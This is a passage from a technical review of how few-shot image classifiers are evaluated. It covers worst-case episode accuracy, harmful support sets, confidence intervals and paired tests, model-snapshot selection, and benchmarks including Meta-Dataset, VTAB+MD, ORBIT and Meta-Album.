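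*Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies the aim of improving performance on the worst fraction of tasks outside image classification, to train models that learn how a system responds to inputs.

### The worst of 500 episodes

An alphabet's accuracy is itself an average over many episodes, but a user of a few-shot classifier may collect only one support set. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) therefore argue in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* for reporting accuracy on the worst episode. They tested several methods on 500 mini-ImageNet episodes, each 5-way 1-shot.

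| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Ten worst episodes | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-Cosine | 61.7% | 10.1 | 36.1% | 24.3% |
| MixtFSL | 64.3% | 9.9 | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| S2M2_R | 64.9% | 9.2 | 42.9% | 37.6% |
| LR-DC | 68.6% | 10.3 | 42.7% | 37.3% |

LR-DC leads S2M2_R by 3.6 points on average but has no advantage in the worst episodes. The usual confidence interval doesn't show how low accuracy falls in those episodes, because it measures uncertainty about the average and not the spread of individual episodes. For LR-DC, it extends less than a point either side of the average.

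Accuracy on the single worst episode is a noisy measure, however, and it tends to fall as researchers run more episodes. Fu and colleagues say that the worst episode and the ten worst rank the methods consistently, but Negative-Cosine and MixtFSL swap places between the two rankings. The ten worst episodes are a steadier basis for comparison.

Fu and colleagues suggest estimating worst-case accuracy as the average minus three standard deviations. The estimate for LR-DC, 37.7%, is close, but the estimate for Negative-Cosine, 31.4%, is 7 points too high. To raise the average and reduce the spread, they fine-tune only the last part of the backbone, penalize changes to the embeddings of base-class images, and combine the predictions of four models. They report that this improved both average and worst-case accuracy.

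*A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) offers another way to report the spread in accuracy. It uses a separate, generic network to measure how hard each episode is, then plots a method's accuracy against hardness. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as hardness rose. Such a plot would show whether a method loses more accuracy than other methods on hard episodes, although the paper left a full test of the measure to future work.

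### Badly chosen support images

Episodes differ in their classes as well as their images. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) isolated the effect of the support images by keeping a task's classes and queries fixed and searching for the most harmful support set, without altering any image. For each class, they set aside 400 candidate support images and 200 queries.

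1. Choose random support images for all five classes.
2. Try every candidate for one support image, leaving the others unchanged, and keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the queries.
3. Do the same for each of the other support images.
4. Go through the whole support set twice more.

In a one-shot example from CIFAR-FS, the starting images gave 73.5% accuracy. Replacing the snail picture lowered it to 53.8%, and replacing the red pepper lowered it to 37%. After one pass through all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%. The same search can look for the best support set instead of the worst. The table gives results for 5-way tasks on mini-ImageNet.

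| Method | Examples per class | Worst found | Average | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | 6.1% | 47.1% | 71.4% |
| MAML | 5 | 10.2% | 57.7% | 79.6% |
| MAML | 10 | 20.9% | 59.5% | 79.9% |
| Prototypical networks | 1 | 4.7% | 53.4% | 76.5% |
| Prototypical networks | 5 | 9.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| Prototypical networks | 10 | 15.4% | 75.9% | 87.3% |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 1 | 4.8% | 59.0% | 80.4% |
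| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 5 | 9.5% | 75.5% | 85.4% |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 10 | 15.9% | 80.2% | 90.6% |

With one or five examples per class, the worst support sets give accuracy far below the 20% expected from guessing. Even ten examples per class do little to prevent this. But prototypical networks are more accurate with the best single image of each class than with five random ones.

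These figures show how low accuracy can fall rather than how low it is likely to fall, because the search uses the query labels to find a terrible support set among the roughly 10 trillion possible in a one-shot task. The worst of Fu and colleagues' 500 random episodes, at 37.3% for LR-DC, is a better guide to ordinary bad luck. But a single task can have many harmful sets. In one CIFAR-FS task, 3,335 of the 3,991 different sets that the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy. Most of the harmful images that Agarwal and colleagues show look like normal, correctly labelled examples, so a person choosing support images might not notice the problem.

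This failure can occur even when the classes are easy to separate. Suppose the images of class A lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and those of class B at 4, 6 and 7. A boundary at 3.5 separates them perfectly. But if the support images are those at 3 and 7, the boundary falls halfway between them, at 5, and the B image at 4 is misclassified. Real embeddings have far more dimensions in which a single image can be unrepresentative. On one CIFAR-FS test task, accuracy was 2.9% with the worst one-shot support set, while a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class, using the same embeddings, reached 94.3%.

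Agarwal and colleagues conclude that few-shot learning needs classes that are more compact and further apart than ordinary classification does. They prove that, in a simplified two-class problem, a large enough gap between the classes keeps classification accurate for almost any choice of support images. The gap in their proof grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but they don't show that a smaller gap would fail.

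They also tried to remove the weakness by training on the most harmful support sets. For MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS, this raised worst-case accuracy from 9.7% to 93.5% on the training classes, but accuracy on new classes slipped from 5.3% to 5.0%. Training had pulled the training classes into tight, widely separated clusters, while the new classes remained too spread out for a single image to represent them reliably.

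## How far can a ranking of methods be trusted?

Many leads in the comparisons so far are small. On mini-ImageNet, MetaOptNet and the frozen embedding of Tian and colleagues differ by 0.6 points with one example per class, and FEAT leads prototypical networks by 1.5 points with five examples per class. Leads this small may depend on which episodes, photographs or classes were in the test, or on how researchers chose the final version of each model.

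### The usual confidence interval

Few-shot papers usually report a 95% confidence interval of

mean accuracy ± 1.96 × s / √T,

where T is the number of episodes and s is the standard deviation of accuracy across them. In the one-shot mini-ImageNet tests of Fu and colleagues, s was about 10 points. With that value, the interval extends 0.8 points either side of the mean for 600 episodes, and 0.2 points for the 10,000 episodes that *Laplacian Regularized Few-Shot Learning* (2020) and many other papers use.

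A handful of tasks, or episodes, is not enough to rank methods reliably. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on a single one-shot task with satellite images could range from below 50% to above 80%. Some earlier comparisons of pre-trained models had used only one to three tasks.

But the confidence interval covers only the variation from randomly drawing episodes from mini-ImageNet's 20 novel classes and their 12,000 photographs. It would shrink towards zero if we kept drawing episodes, but we would still learn nothing about how the method performs on other classes or photographs, or after a second training run.

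### Drawing other test classes

Setlur and colleagues measured how much a comparison between models depends on the choice of test classes. They took two trained models, a prototypical network and a MetaOptNet with ridge regression, whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over a pool of 120 ImageNet classes not seen in training. They then drew 100 sets of 20 test classes from the pool and compared the models on 20,000 tasks from each set.

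The worse model scored higher in 15% of the draws. In 25%, the better model led by more than 1 point, so the test overstated the true gap by more than 0.5 points. The table also gives results for other pools and training sets.

| Training classes | Pool | Test classes drawn | True gap | Order reversed | Gap overstated by over 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, mini-ImageNet | 120 | 20 | 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
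| 64, mini-ImageNet | 552 | 20 | 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 64, mini-ImageNet | 552 | 20 | 1.0 | 10% | 12% |
| 64, tieredImageNet | 552 | 20 | 0.5 | 20% | 23% |
| 64, tieredImageNet | 552 | 160 | 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| 351, tieredImageNet | 552 | 20 | 0.5 | 9% | 15% |
| 351, tieredImageNet | 552 | 160 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% |

With only 100 draws per row, the rise from 15% to 20% in the larger pool could be chance, but the fall from 20% to zero with 160 test classes is too large to be. Rankings are more stable in ordinary image classification. When Setlur and colleagues compared two classifiers with a true gap of 0.5 points on random subsets of 100 test images per class, the order reversed in only 3% of cases.

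A single model's accuracy varied far more than the gap between two models, because a difficult set of classes lowers both models' scores. Across draws of 20 classes from the pool of 120, a prototypical network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.49 points, so a 95% range would extend almost 5 points either side of the mean. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the reversals and overstatements in the mini-ImageNet rows imply that the gap has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. A lead would then have to be about 1 to 1.5 points before we could rule out a lucky draw of classes. FEAT's lead over prototypical networks is at the edge of this range, and the 0.6 points between MetaOptNet and the frozen embedding are well below it. This estimate comes from two fairly similar methods, and the gap could vary more between less similar ones.

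Setlur and colleagues recommend testing on more novel classes and training on more base classes, for instance by using tieredImageNet and Meta-Dataset alongside the smaller benchmarks. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), which covers comparisons of image classifiers more generally, recommends reporting how stable a benchmark's rankings are as well as an interval for each score. Redrawing the test classes is one way to measure that stability.

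### Reusing the same images

Episodes also share images. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 images, so 600 episodes use each mini-ImageNet test photograph five times on average, and 10,000 episodes use it 83 times. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, call the usual interval "closed" because it describes what would happen if someone repeated the test on exactly the same data. They propose an "open" interval, for which no image may appear in two tasks. The number of possible tasks is then about

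T ≈ CN / (K(Q + S)),

where C is the number of test classes, N the number of images in each, K the number of classes per task, and S and Q the numbers of support and query images per class. For mini-ImageNet this gives 12,000 / 100 = 120 tasks. With s still at 10 points, the interval grows to 1.8 points either side of the mean.

Lafargue and colleagues computed both intervals on nine datasets from Meta-Dataset, using 600 episodes for the closed version. The table shows the 5-way 5-shot accuracy of a logistic regression classifier trained on CLIP's image features.

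| Dataset | Test images | Closed interval | Open interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6% ± 0.5 | 84.0% ± 4.5 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8% ± 0.9 | 69.9% ± 5.6 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.6% ± 0.5 | 91.0% ± 0.9 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 83.0% ± 0.9 | 77.0% ± 0.9 |
| Quick, Draw! sketches | 7,710,295 | 75.8% ± 0.7 | 75.5% ± 0.4 |

Open intervals are on average 3.8 times as wide as closed ones (the paper's text swaps the two by mistake). On the largest datasets, open intervals are narrower than closed ones because 600 episodes leave many of the images unused.

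An open interval accounts for more sources of variation on Omniglot than on mini-ImageNet. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, and a task with five support images and 15 queries per class uses all of them. No character can then appear in two tasks, so the interval reflects the choice of characters as well as drawings. The 120 mini-ImageNet tasks would still use each of the 20 classes 30 times, so an open interval for that benchmark leaves out most of the variation that Setlur and colleagues found.

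Both procedures draw from the same traffic signs, yet their averages in the table differ by 6 points, far more than either interval would explain. Sampling without reuse must have changed the mix of tasks, probably because larger classes take longer to run out of images and so appear in more tasks.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Wide open intervals leave many comparisons undecided. Lafargue and colleagues recover some of the lost precision with paired tests, which run both methods on the same tasks and compute an interval for the difference in accuracy on each task. The variance of that difference is

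Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two methods' accuracies on a task. Tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, which makes the covariance positive and the variance smaller. On traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for their difference over 600 tasks is 0.6 points either side with pairing and 1.1 without it.

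Two sets of image features, each adapted in three ways, gave six methods and 135 pairwise comparisons across nine datasets. The usual closed intervals gave a clear winner in 114 comparisons, open intervals in 57, and paired tests on tasks without reused images in 94. The paired tests failed to confirm 12 of the 114 original conclusions and reversed one. The reversed conclusion was that fine-tuned features from DINO, a network trained without labels, beat class averages of CLIP features on traffic signs. Lafargue and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that one method can win on a particular dataset and lose on the wider distribution. But average accuracy on the traffic-sign dataset fell by 6 points when images were not reused, so the changed mix of tasks may explain the reversal instead.

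They also looked for the number of queries that gives the narrowest open interval. Fewer queries per task leave enough images for more tasks, but make each task's accuracy noisier. They derive

Var(mean accuracy) = (K / NC) × (αQ + β/Q + γ),

where α, β and γ depend on the data and the method. If α is positive, the variance is lowest at Q = √(β/α). These constants are hard to estimate, so they found the best values by experiment: one query per class for one-shot tasks, about five for five-shot and about seven for ten-shot. The customary 15 is too many for this purpose. On mini-ImageNet, using five queries instead of 15 would double the number of separate five-shot tasks to 240. The change helped only a little in their own comparisons, raising the number with a clear winner from 94 to 97.

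Lafargue and colleagues recommend that researchers fix the random seed, run every method on identical tasks and publish the accuracy on each task, so that later papers can make paired comparisons too. They warn that confidence intervals become unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%, as it is on the easier Omniglot tests.

A method can clearly win a paired test even when its lead is negligible. Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network, on the same 6,000 tasks. LoRA led by 0.85 points, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in a million. However, the difference was not significant on six of the ten datasets.

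Papers from 2026 vary in how well they account for uncertainty. *Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices* (2026) draws 1,000 episodes with replacement and treats their results as independent. Its strict correction for multiple comparisons doesn't address the reuse of images. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), which classifies signals from a fibre-optic sensor, distinguishes uncertainty due to the choice of support set from uncertainty due to the limited test set. Its chosen method averaged 96.81% over 20 random support sets, with an interval of 0.2 points either side. But the test set has only 720 images, which alone would give an interval of about 1.3 points either side even if all the images were independent. The paper notes that its paired tests cover only the choice of support set.

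### Choosing which version of a model to test

Researchers typically save a snapshot of a model after each round of training and repeat training with different settings. They usually keep the snapshot with the highest accuracy on the validation classes. In ordinary machine learning, validation and test images come from the same distribution, but mini-ImageNet's 16 validation classes differ from its 20 test classes, so the snapshot that is best on the validation classes may not be best on the test classes.

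Setlur and colleagues saw this when they trained a prototypical network with all 64 base classes in each episode. Validation accuracy rose or stayed level throughout training, but accuracy on the novel classes began to fall after round 30. They ranked snapshots of the network by each accuracy and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For the snapshots after round 30 it was about −0.12, so ranking by validation accuracy ordered only 44% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance.

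This was an especially bad case, but the correlation was also weak on CIFAR-FS and FC100 for every method tested. It was consistently higher for ordinary image classification and for the shoe tasks, where validation and test tasks come from the same distribution.

On FC100, choosing a snapshot by validation accuracy instead of taking the one that did best on the test classes lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points for prototypical networks, 0.9 for first-order MAML, and 1.1 and 1.2 for the two versions of MetaOptNet. The best snapshots of different methods often differed by less than 1.5 points. These losses somewhat overstate the problem, because nobody can fairly choose a snapshot by its test score. They affect a ranking because they vary between methods, here by up to 0.5 points. A poor choice of snapshot can also make a good training setting look bad, and researchers may then discard that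 setting.

An alternative is to validate on new photographs of the base classes. Setlur and colleagues compared the two approaches in two cases and found the following accuracies on novel classes.

| Basis for choosing the snapshot | Prototypical networks, tieredImageNet | MetaOptNet, support vector machine, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of base classes | 80.45% | 80.49% |
| Validation classes | 80.05% | 82.65% |
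| Novel classes (best possible) | 80.45% | 82.79% |

Using base classes led to the best possible choice on tieredImageNet but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-FS, where the model kept improving on familiar classes while getting worse on new ones. Setlur and colleagues suggest considering both approaches. On this evidence, validation classes are the safer default, since using them lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points in the two cases. A third option is to train several times, leaving out different base classes each time, and average the accuracy on the classes left out. That would reduce the dependence on one small set of validation classes, but it takes much more computation, and Setlur and colleagues did not test it.

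### Checking a model on a single task

A user of a few-shot classifier on one real task faces a harder version of the same problem, because they have no validation classes or labelled queries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) tested whether four common techniques could estimate a model's accuracy from the support set alone.

- Hold-out validation trains on part of the support set and tests on the rest.
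- Five-fold cross-validation splits the support set into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four.
- Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same with one image at a time.
- Bootstrapping repeatedly draws a new support set from the old one, with repeats, and tests on the images it missed.

The table shows results for 5-way 5-shot tasks on mini-ImageNet. The last four columns give the average error, in points, when estimating accuracy on a single task.

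| Method | True average accuracy | Average five-fold estimate | Hold-out error | Five-fold error | Leave-one-out error | Bootstrap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 66.1% | 64.0% | 16.6 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| R2D2 | 63.6% | 62.3% | 16.8 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| Baseline++ | 64.1% | 63.3% | 18.2 | 11.5 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 59.4% | 57.2% | 19.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 21.7 |
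| MAML | 59.8% | 59.8% | 26.1 | 13.6 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

Five-fold cross-validation estimates MAML's average accuracy almost perfectly, but its estimates for individual tasks are typically off by 13.6 points. Shimabucoro and colleagues report that every combination of learning method and estimation technique was off by more than 10 points at least about half the time. Much of this error is unavoidable with 25 labelled images. If a model is right 66% of the time, its score on 25 independent test images will differ from 66% by about 7.6 points on average, which is not far below the 9.0-point error for prototypical networks.

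Leave-one-out cross-validation usually works well in statistics, but here it removes one of only five examples of a class and then tests the model on that example. A model that favours classes with more examples will misclassify it. This probably explains why the technique estimated MAML's accuracy at 17%, below chance. The error grew when tasks had more classes and fewer examples of each, as we would expect from this explanation.

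A user may only need to know which model is best, not how accurate it is. Shimabucoro and colleagues used the same techniques to rank the five methods separately for each task, but the correlation between the estimated and true rankings never exceeded about 0.4. On mini-ImageNet, picking a method for each task by leave-one-out cross-validation gave 64.3% accuracy, less than the 66.1% from always using prototypical networks. Picking with the query labels would have given 71.4%, so better selection could add up to about 5 points over prototypical networks. On CIFAR-FS, picking by bootstrapping gave 73.4%, 1.4 points more than the best single method. Tuning one setting of the fine-tuning baseline by five-fold cross-validation worked better, raising its accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 59.4% to 62.1%.

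*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Chavhan and colleagues, 2024), the expanded version of the study, still finds accuracy estimates for single tasks unreliable, but concludes that existing techniques provide enough information to choose between methods on a task. Both versions recommend cross-validation with few folds for estimating accuracy, and bootstrapping or cross-validation with many folds for choosing between models.

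The 2023 paper also proposes estimates that combine the support set with a method's record on training and validation tasks. This could reduce the noise from having so few labels, but the record would be a poor guide if the new task differed greatly from the earlier ones. According to the paper, average accuracy is a reasonable measure for a recommendation system, which can tolerate poor results for a few users. The paper considers it unsuitable for medical diagnosis, where one task may be detecting a particular disease and failing at it would mean systematic misdiagnosis.

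## What do the proposed replacements test?

Omniglot and mini-ImageNet change little between training and testing except the classes. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several benchmarks with more kinds of images, less regular tasks or more realistic recording conditions.

### How Meta-Dataset builds a task

Triantafillou and colleagues objected that the standard benchmarks test a model only on the dataset it trained on and do not account for how closely the classes in a task are related. Their benchmark, Meta-Dataset, combines ten existing datasets. Besides Omniglot and ImageNet, the other eight cover 102 aircraft models, 200 bird species, 47 types of texture, 345 categories of sketches from the game *Quick, Draw!*, nearly 1,500 species of fungi, 102 kinds of flower, 43 German traffic signs, and 80 classes of everyday objects cropped from MSCOCO photographs.

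Traffic signs and MSCOCO serve only for testing. The other eight datasets each supply separate training, validation and test classes. The ImageNet split follows the WordNet hierarchy, with carnivores for validation, devices for testing and the remaining 712 classes for training. Omniglot keeps its original split by alphabet but uses the five smallest background alphabets for validation.

Every task uses a single dataset. The sampling goes as follows.

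1. Pick one of the datasets, all with equal probability.
2. Pick the classes. For most datasets, draw a number from 5 up to 50 (or the number available), then draw that many classes at random. For Omniglot, pick an alphabet first, then draw the number in the same way and that many characters from the alphabet. For ImageNet, pick a group in the WordNet hierarchy and use its classes, up to a limit of 50. A narrow group gives a task with fine distinctions and a broad group gives an easier mixture.
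3. Set aside q query images per class, where q is 10 or half the size of the smallest class, whichever is less.
4. Choose the total number of support images, |S| = min(500, Σ ⌈β × min(100, n_c − q)⌉). Here n_c is the number of images in class c, and β is a random number between 0 and 1.
5. Give each class one support image and divide the rest roughly in proportion to class size, after multiplying each size by a random factor between ½ and 2.

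Suppose a task has five flower classes with 40, 60, 80, 100 and 220 images, and β is 0.2. Each class supplies 10 queries, and the formula gives 68 support images in total. If we leave out the random factor, the classes receive 6, 8, 11, 13 and 28 support images, with two lost to rounding. The largest class then makes up 42% of the support set but only 20% of the queries, so a classifier that learns to favour common classes will make more mistakes.

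### Training on one dataset or eight

Triantafillou and colleagues trained seven methods twice, once on ImageNet's training classes alone and once on the training classes of all eight datasets. One of the seven, Proto-MAML, is their own combination of prototypical networks and MAML. It relies on the fact that the squared distance between an embedding f(x) and a prototype c_k expands to

−‖f(x) − c_k‖² = 2c_k · f(x) − ‖c_k‖² − ‖f(x)‖².

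The last term is the same for every class, so classification by prototypes is equivalent to a linear layer with weights 2c_k and offsets −‖c_k‖². For the query at (4, 3) in the earlier worked episode, this layer gives class A a score of 17, B 16 and C 8, which ranks the classes in the same order as the distances do. Proto-MAML starts its last layer from these weights and offsets instead of from zero, then adapts the whole network to the support set as MAML does.

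The table gives accuracy for three of the methods, averaged over 600 episodes per dataset.

| Test classes from | Fine-tuning, ImageNet | Fine-tuning, all eight | Prototypical, ImageNet | Prototypical, all eight | Proto-MAML, ImageNet | Proto-MAML, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 45.8% | 43.1% | 50.5% | 44.5% | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| Omniglot | 60.9% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 79.6% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
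| Aircraft | 68.7% | 72.0% | 53.1% | 71.1% | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 57.3% | 59.8% | 68.8% | 67.0% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Textures | 69.1% | 69.1% | 66.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| Quick, Draw! | 42.6% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 64.9% | 51.5% | 66.8% |
| Fungi | 38.2% | 38.2% | 39.7% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Flowers | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Traffic signs (test only) | 66.8% | 66.7% | 47.1% | 46.5% | 48.8% | 52.4% |
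| MSCOCO (test only) | 34.9% | 35.2% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 41.7% |

Compared with training on ImageNet alone, training on all eight datasets raised every method's accuracy on Omniglot, aircraft and Quick, Draw!, but lowered it on ImageNet. Prototypical networks gained almost 20 points on Omniglot. Because the test tasks are the same, this gain is a fairly direct measure of how much training on other alphabets helps. Relation networks scored 45.4% on Omniglot after training on ImageNet alone, the second-lowest of the seven methods, and 86.6% after training on all eight datasets, the highest.

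The two test-only datasets, MSCOCO and traffic signs, test robustness better because neither training set includes them. On MSCOCO, the broader training lowered accuracy for six of the seven methods. On traffic signs, three methods improved, three got worse and fine-tuning stayed level. The broader training therefore helped mainly with the kinds of image it included.

The ranking of methods depends on how the results are combined. Triantafillou and colleagues rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks, which puts Proto-MAML first after training on ImageNet, followed by prototypical networks and fine-tuning. But fine-tuning has a higher average accuracy than prototypical networks (57.0% versus 56.1%) because of its large leads on traffic signs and aircraft. A method's settings can affect accuracy as much as the choice of method. A larger step size for MAML raised its accuracy from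 38.7% to 55.6% on Omniglot and from 34.5% to 56.2% on aircraft.

The varied tasks also reveal differences between methods that a fixed format would hide. Prototypical networks and Proto-MAML did best with very few examples per class but gained less from additional examples than fine-tuning, matching networks and MAML did. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy by number of classes and number of examples, as well as average accuracy.

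"Meta-Dataset" measures the value of training on episodes by comparing each meta-learner with an ordinary classifier that uses the same classification rule only at test time. When the models were trained on ImageNet alone, episodes usually gave a small advantage. When they were trained on all eight datasets, this advantage often disappeared, and episodes sometimes made results worse.

Researchers later added MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as test-only datasets, bringing the number of unseen datasets to five, as *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes. The support and query images of a task still come from the same source. The variation in task size is not a distribution shift for the meta-learners either, because they trained on tasks sampled by the same procedure.

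### VTAB+MD and large pre-trained networks

Meta-learning researchers used Meta-Dataset, while researchers who fine-tune large pre-trained networks used the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). In *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) merged the two into VTAB+MD to compare both groups of methods. VTAB+MD has eight test datasets from Meta-Dataset and 18 tasks from VTAB. It uses all of ImageNet for training and omits each dataset that would have overlapped from one of the two benchmarks.

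A VTAB task provides 1,000 labelled images in total, or about ten per class for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Some tasks test skills other than naming objects, such as counting the objects in a picture or finding the position of a shape.

The main transfer method is Big Transfer (BiT), which trains an ordinary classifier on a large image collection and then fine-tunes it. Its competitors include CrossTransformers, a meta-learning method that compares matching parts of the support and query images, and SUR, which combines backbones trained separately on seven datasets. MD-Transfer is a version of Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline.

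| Method | Training images | Meta-Dataset part | VTAB part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | ImageNet | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Proto-MAML | ImageNet | 57.1% | 46.3% |
| MD-Transfer | ImageNet | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| CrossTransformers | ImageNet | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| SUR | Seven datasets | 71.0% | 42.9% |
| BiT, ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| BiT, large network | ImageNet | 75.1% | 68.0% |
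| BiT, large network | 300 million images (JFT) | 79.4% | 70.6% |

The large BiT network wins on both parts, but its size gives it an advantage. The ResNet-18 version, a fairer comparison, trails CrossTransformers by almost 4 points on Meta-Dataset but leads by 12 on VTAB, so which method looks better depends on the benchmark.

Results on the task of locating a simple shape suggest why. BiT's ResNet-18 scores 93.4% and MD-Transfer 83.8%, while CrossTransformers, prototypical networks and Proto-MAML all score below 37%. Recognizing objects requires little information about where they are, so a network trained to do that probably has to change its features for this task. Proto-MAML can change its features, but it takes only ten adaptation steps, compared with 100 for MD-Transfer. This difficulty does not show up on mini-ImageNet, where MAML scores almost as well with a frozen backbone.

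Size did not help on every dataset. On Omniglot, the large network trained on 300 million images reached 76.5%, compared with 84.6% for CrossTransformers and 92.8% for SUR. SUR was trained on other Omniglot characters, but CrossTransformers was trained only on ImageNet. On traffic signs, BiT's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.1% when it was trained on the larger collection instead of ImageNet. That fall is less certain, because Dumoulin and colleagues tested BiT on only 60 episodes per dataset and both scores have margins of error of about 5 points.

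They also tested how much BiT's success depends on having seen similar classes in training. Removing exact copies of test images from the training collection made no difference. Removing the aircraft, bird and fungus classes, about 3% of the images, lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 73.1% on aircraft and from 92.5% to 79.2% on birds, but accuracy on fungi fell by only about a point. A model with such broad training can therefore score high more because it has already trained on similar classes than because it learns well from few examples.

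*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) later reported that a meta-learner scored 73.9% on the Meta-Dataset part, above the 71.5% of a ResNet-18 BiT with larger input images. On VTAB, the meta-learner still trailed, scoring 51.4% against BiT's 64.3%.

### Objects filmed by blind and low-vision users

The photographs in Meta-Dataset are mostly sharp and well framed. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) built *ORBIT* to test models on the blur, bad framing and clutter that a working system would encounter. They asked people who are blind or have low vision to film their own belongings with their phones, so that an app could learn to recognize the objects. The benchmark has 3,822 videos of 486 objects, such as keys, wallets, remote controls and white canes, from 77 people.

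Each task belongs to one person, and the model must tell that person's objects apart. The support set consists of "clean" videos that show each object alone. In the main test, the queries are frames from videos that show it among other things. Support-query shift therefore arises from ordinary use instead of an artificial filter. Massiceti and colleagues trained models on 44 users and tested them on 17 others. (They had merged contributors with only one object, which left 67 users in total.)

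The table gives the share of frames that each method classified correctly. CNAPs uses a network to generate the classifier's settings directly from the support set. The last column is for models trained on Meta-Dataset instead of ORBIT.

| Method | Clean queries | Cluttered queries | Clean queries, trained on Meta-Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 65.2% | 50.3% | 59.0% |
| CNAPs | 66.2% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
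| MAML | 70.6% | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 69.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% |

Clutter lowers accuracy by 15 to 19 points, although the paper's text gives the drop as 10 to 15. Little of the drop comes from objects leaving the picture, because the target is visible in about 95% of frames and a perfect model could score 95.3%.

Training on Meta-Dataset lowers scores by another 6 to 28 points even on clean videos, and MAML falls from first place to last. Meta-Dataset's eight training datasets evidently did not prepare these models for home videos. But part of the drop may come from the change from single images to video, since these models had not trained on video frames.

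Accuracy also varied widely between users, which the average does not show. For some users, prototypical networks identified only about a quarter of the frames correctly. Fine-tuning scored highest on cluttered videos, 3.4 points above prototypical networks, but adapting it to a user took about 100 times as much computation.

ORBIT's realism reduces experimental control, because the cluttered videos differ from the clean ones in background, lighting, viewpoint and neighbouring objects all at once. Its 17 test users are also a small sample, and it doesn't test what a model does when none of the user's objects is in view.

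### Many image domains in a small collection

In *Meta-Album*, Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2022) tried to widen the range of images while keeping the benchmark small enough for ordinary computers. Meta-Album has 40 datasets in ten domains, including insects, plant diseases, microscopy, satellite images, vehicles and printed characters. Its middle-sized version has 40 images per class and about 221,000 images in total, each 128 × 128 pixels. The designers avoided Omniglot, ImageNet and other well-known collections, and released new datasets after successive competitions.

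The 2021 competition used 5-way 5-shot tasks whose training and test classes came from the same dataset. The winner combined several pre-trained backbones and scored between 92% and 99% on the five final datasets. Ullah and colleagues concluded that such tasks had become too easy and began testing on unseen datasets.

Ullah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and compared tests on unseen classes with tests on unseen datasets. Accuracy was lower on unseen datasets, but not dramatically. Prototypical networks did best in both settings, except that fine-tuning was slightly ahead on unseen datasets with one example per class. The shift in this test is limited because an unseen dataset can belong to a domain the model trained on, as when a model trains on fungi and is tested on flowers. They left a test on entirely unseen domains for later.

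They also changed the task format, training the meta-learners on 5-way tasks and testing them on tasks with 2 to 20 classes and 1 to 20 examples per class. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.55 with the number of classes but only 0.1 with the number of examples. The first correlation is partly due to chance accuracy, which falls from 50% with two classes to 5% with 20.

While preparing the images, Ullah and colleagues found that some classes were associated with particular backgrounds, colours or positions, and they left these biases in place. A model may therefore classify images correctly by using the background, and its average accuracy will not show this.

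### Several kinds of vision task

*Meta Omnium* (Bohdal, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a method that learns to classify from few examples can also learn other skills. It has 21 datasets and four types of task: classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object), locating keypoints such as an animal's joints, and regression (predicting a number such as an angle). Classification uses ten Meta-Album datasets. Models train on some of the classification, segmentation and keypoint datasets, and are then tested on new classes from those datasets and on tasks from unseen datasets. They do not train on any regression tasks.

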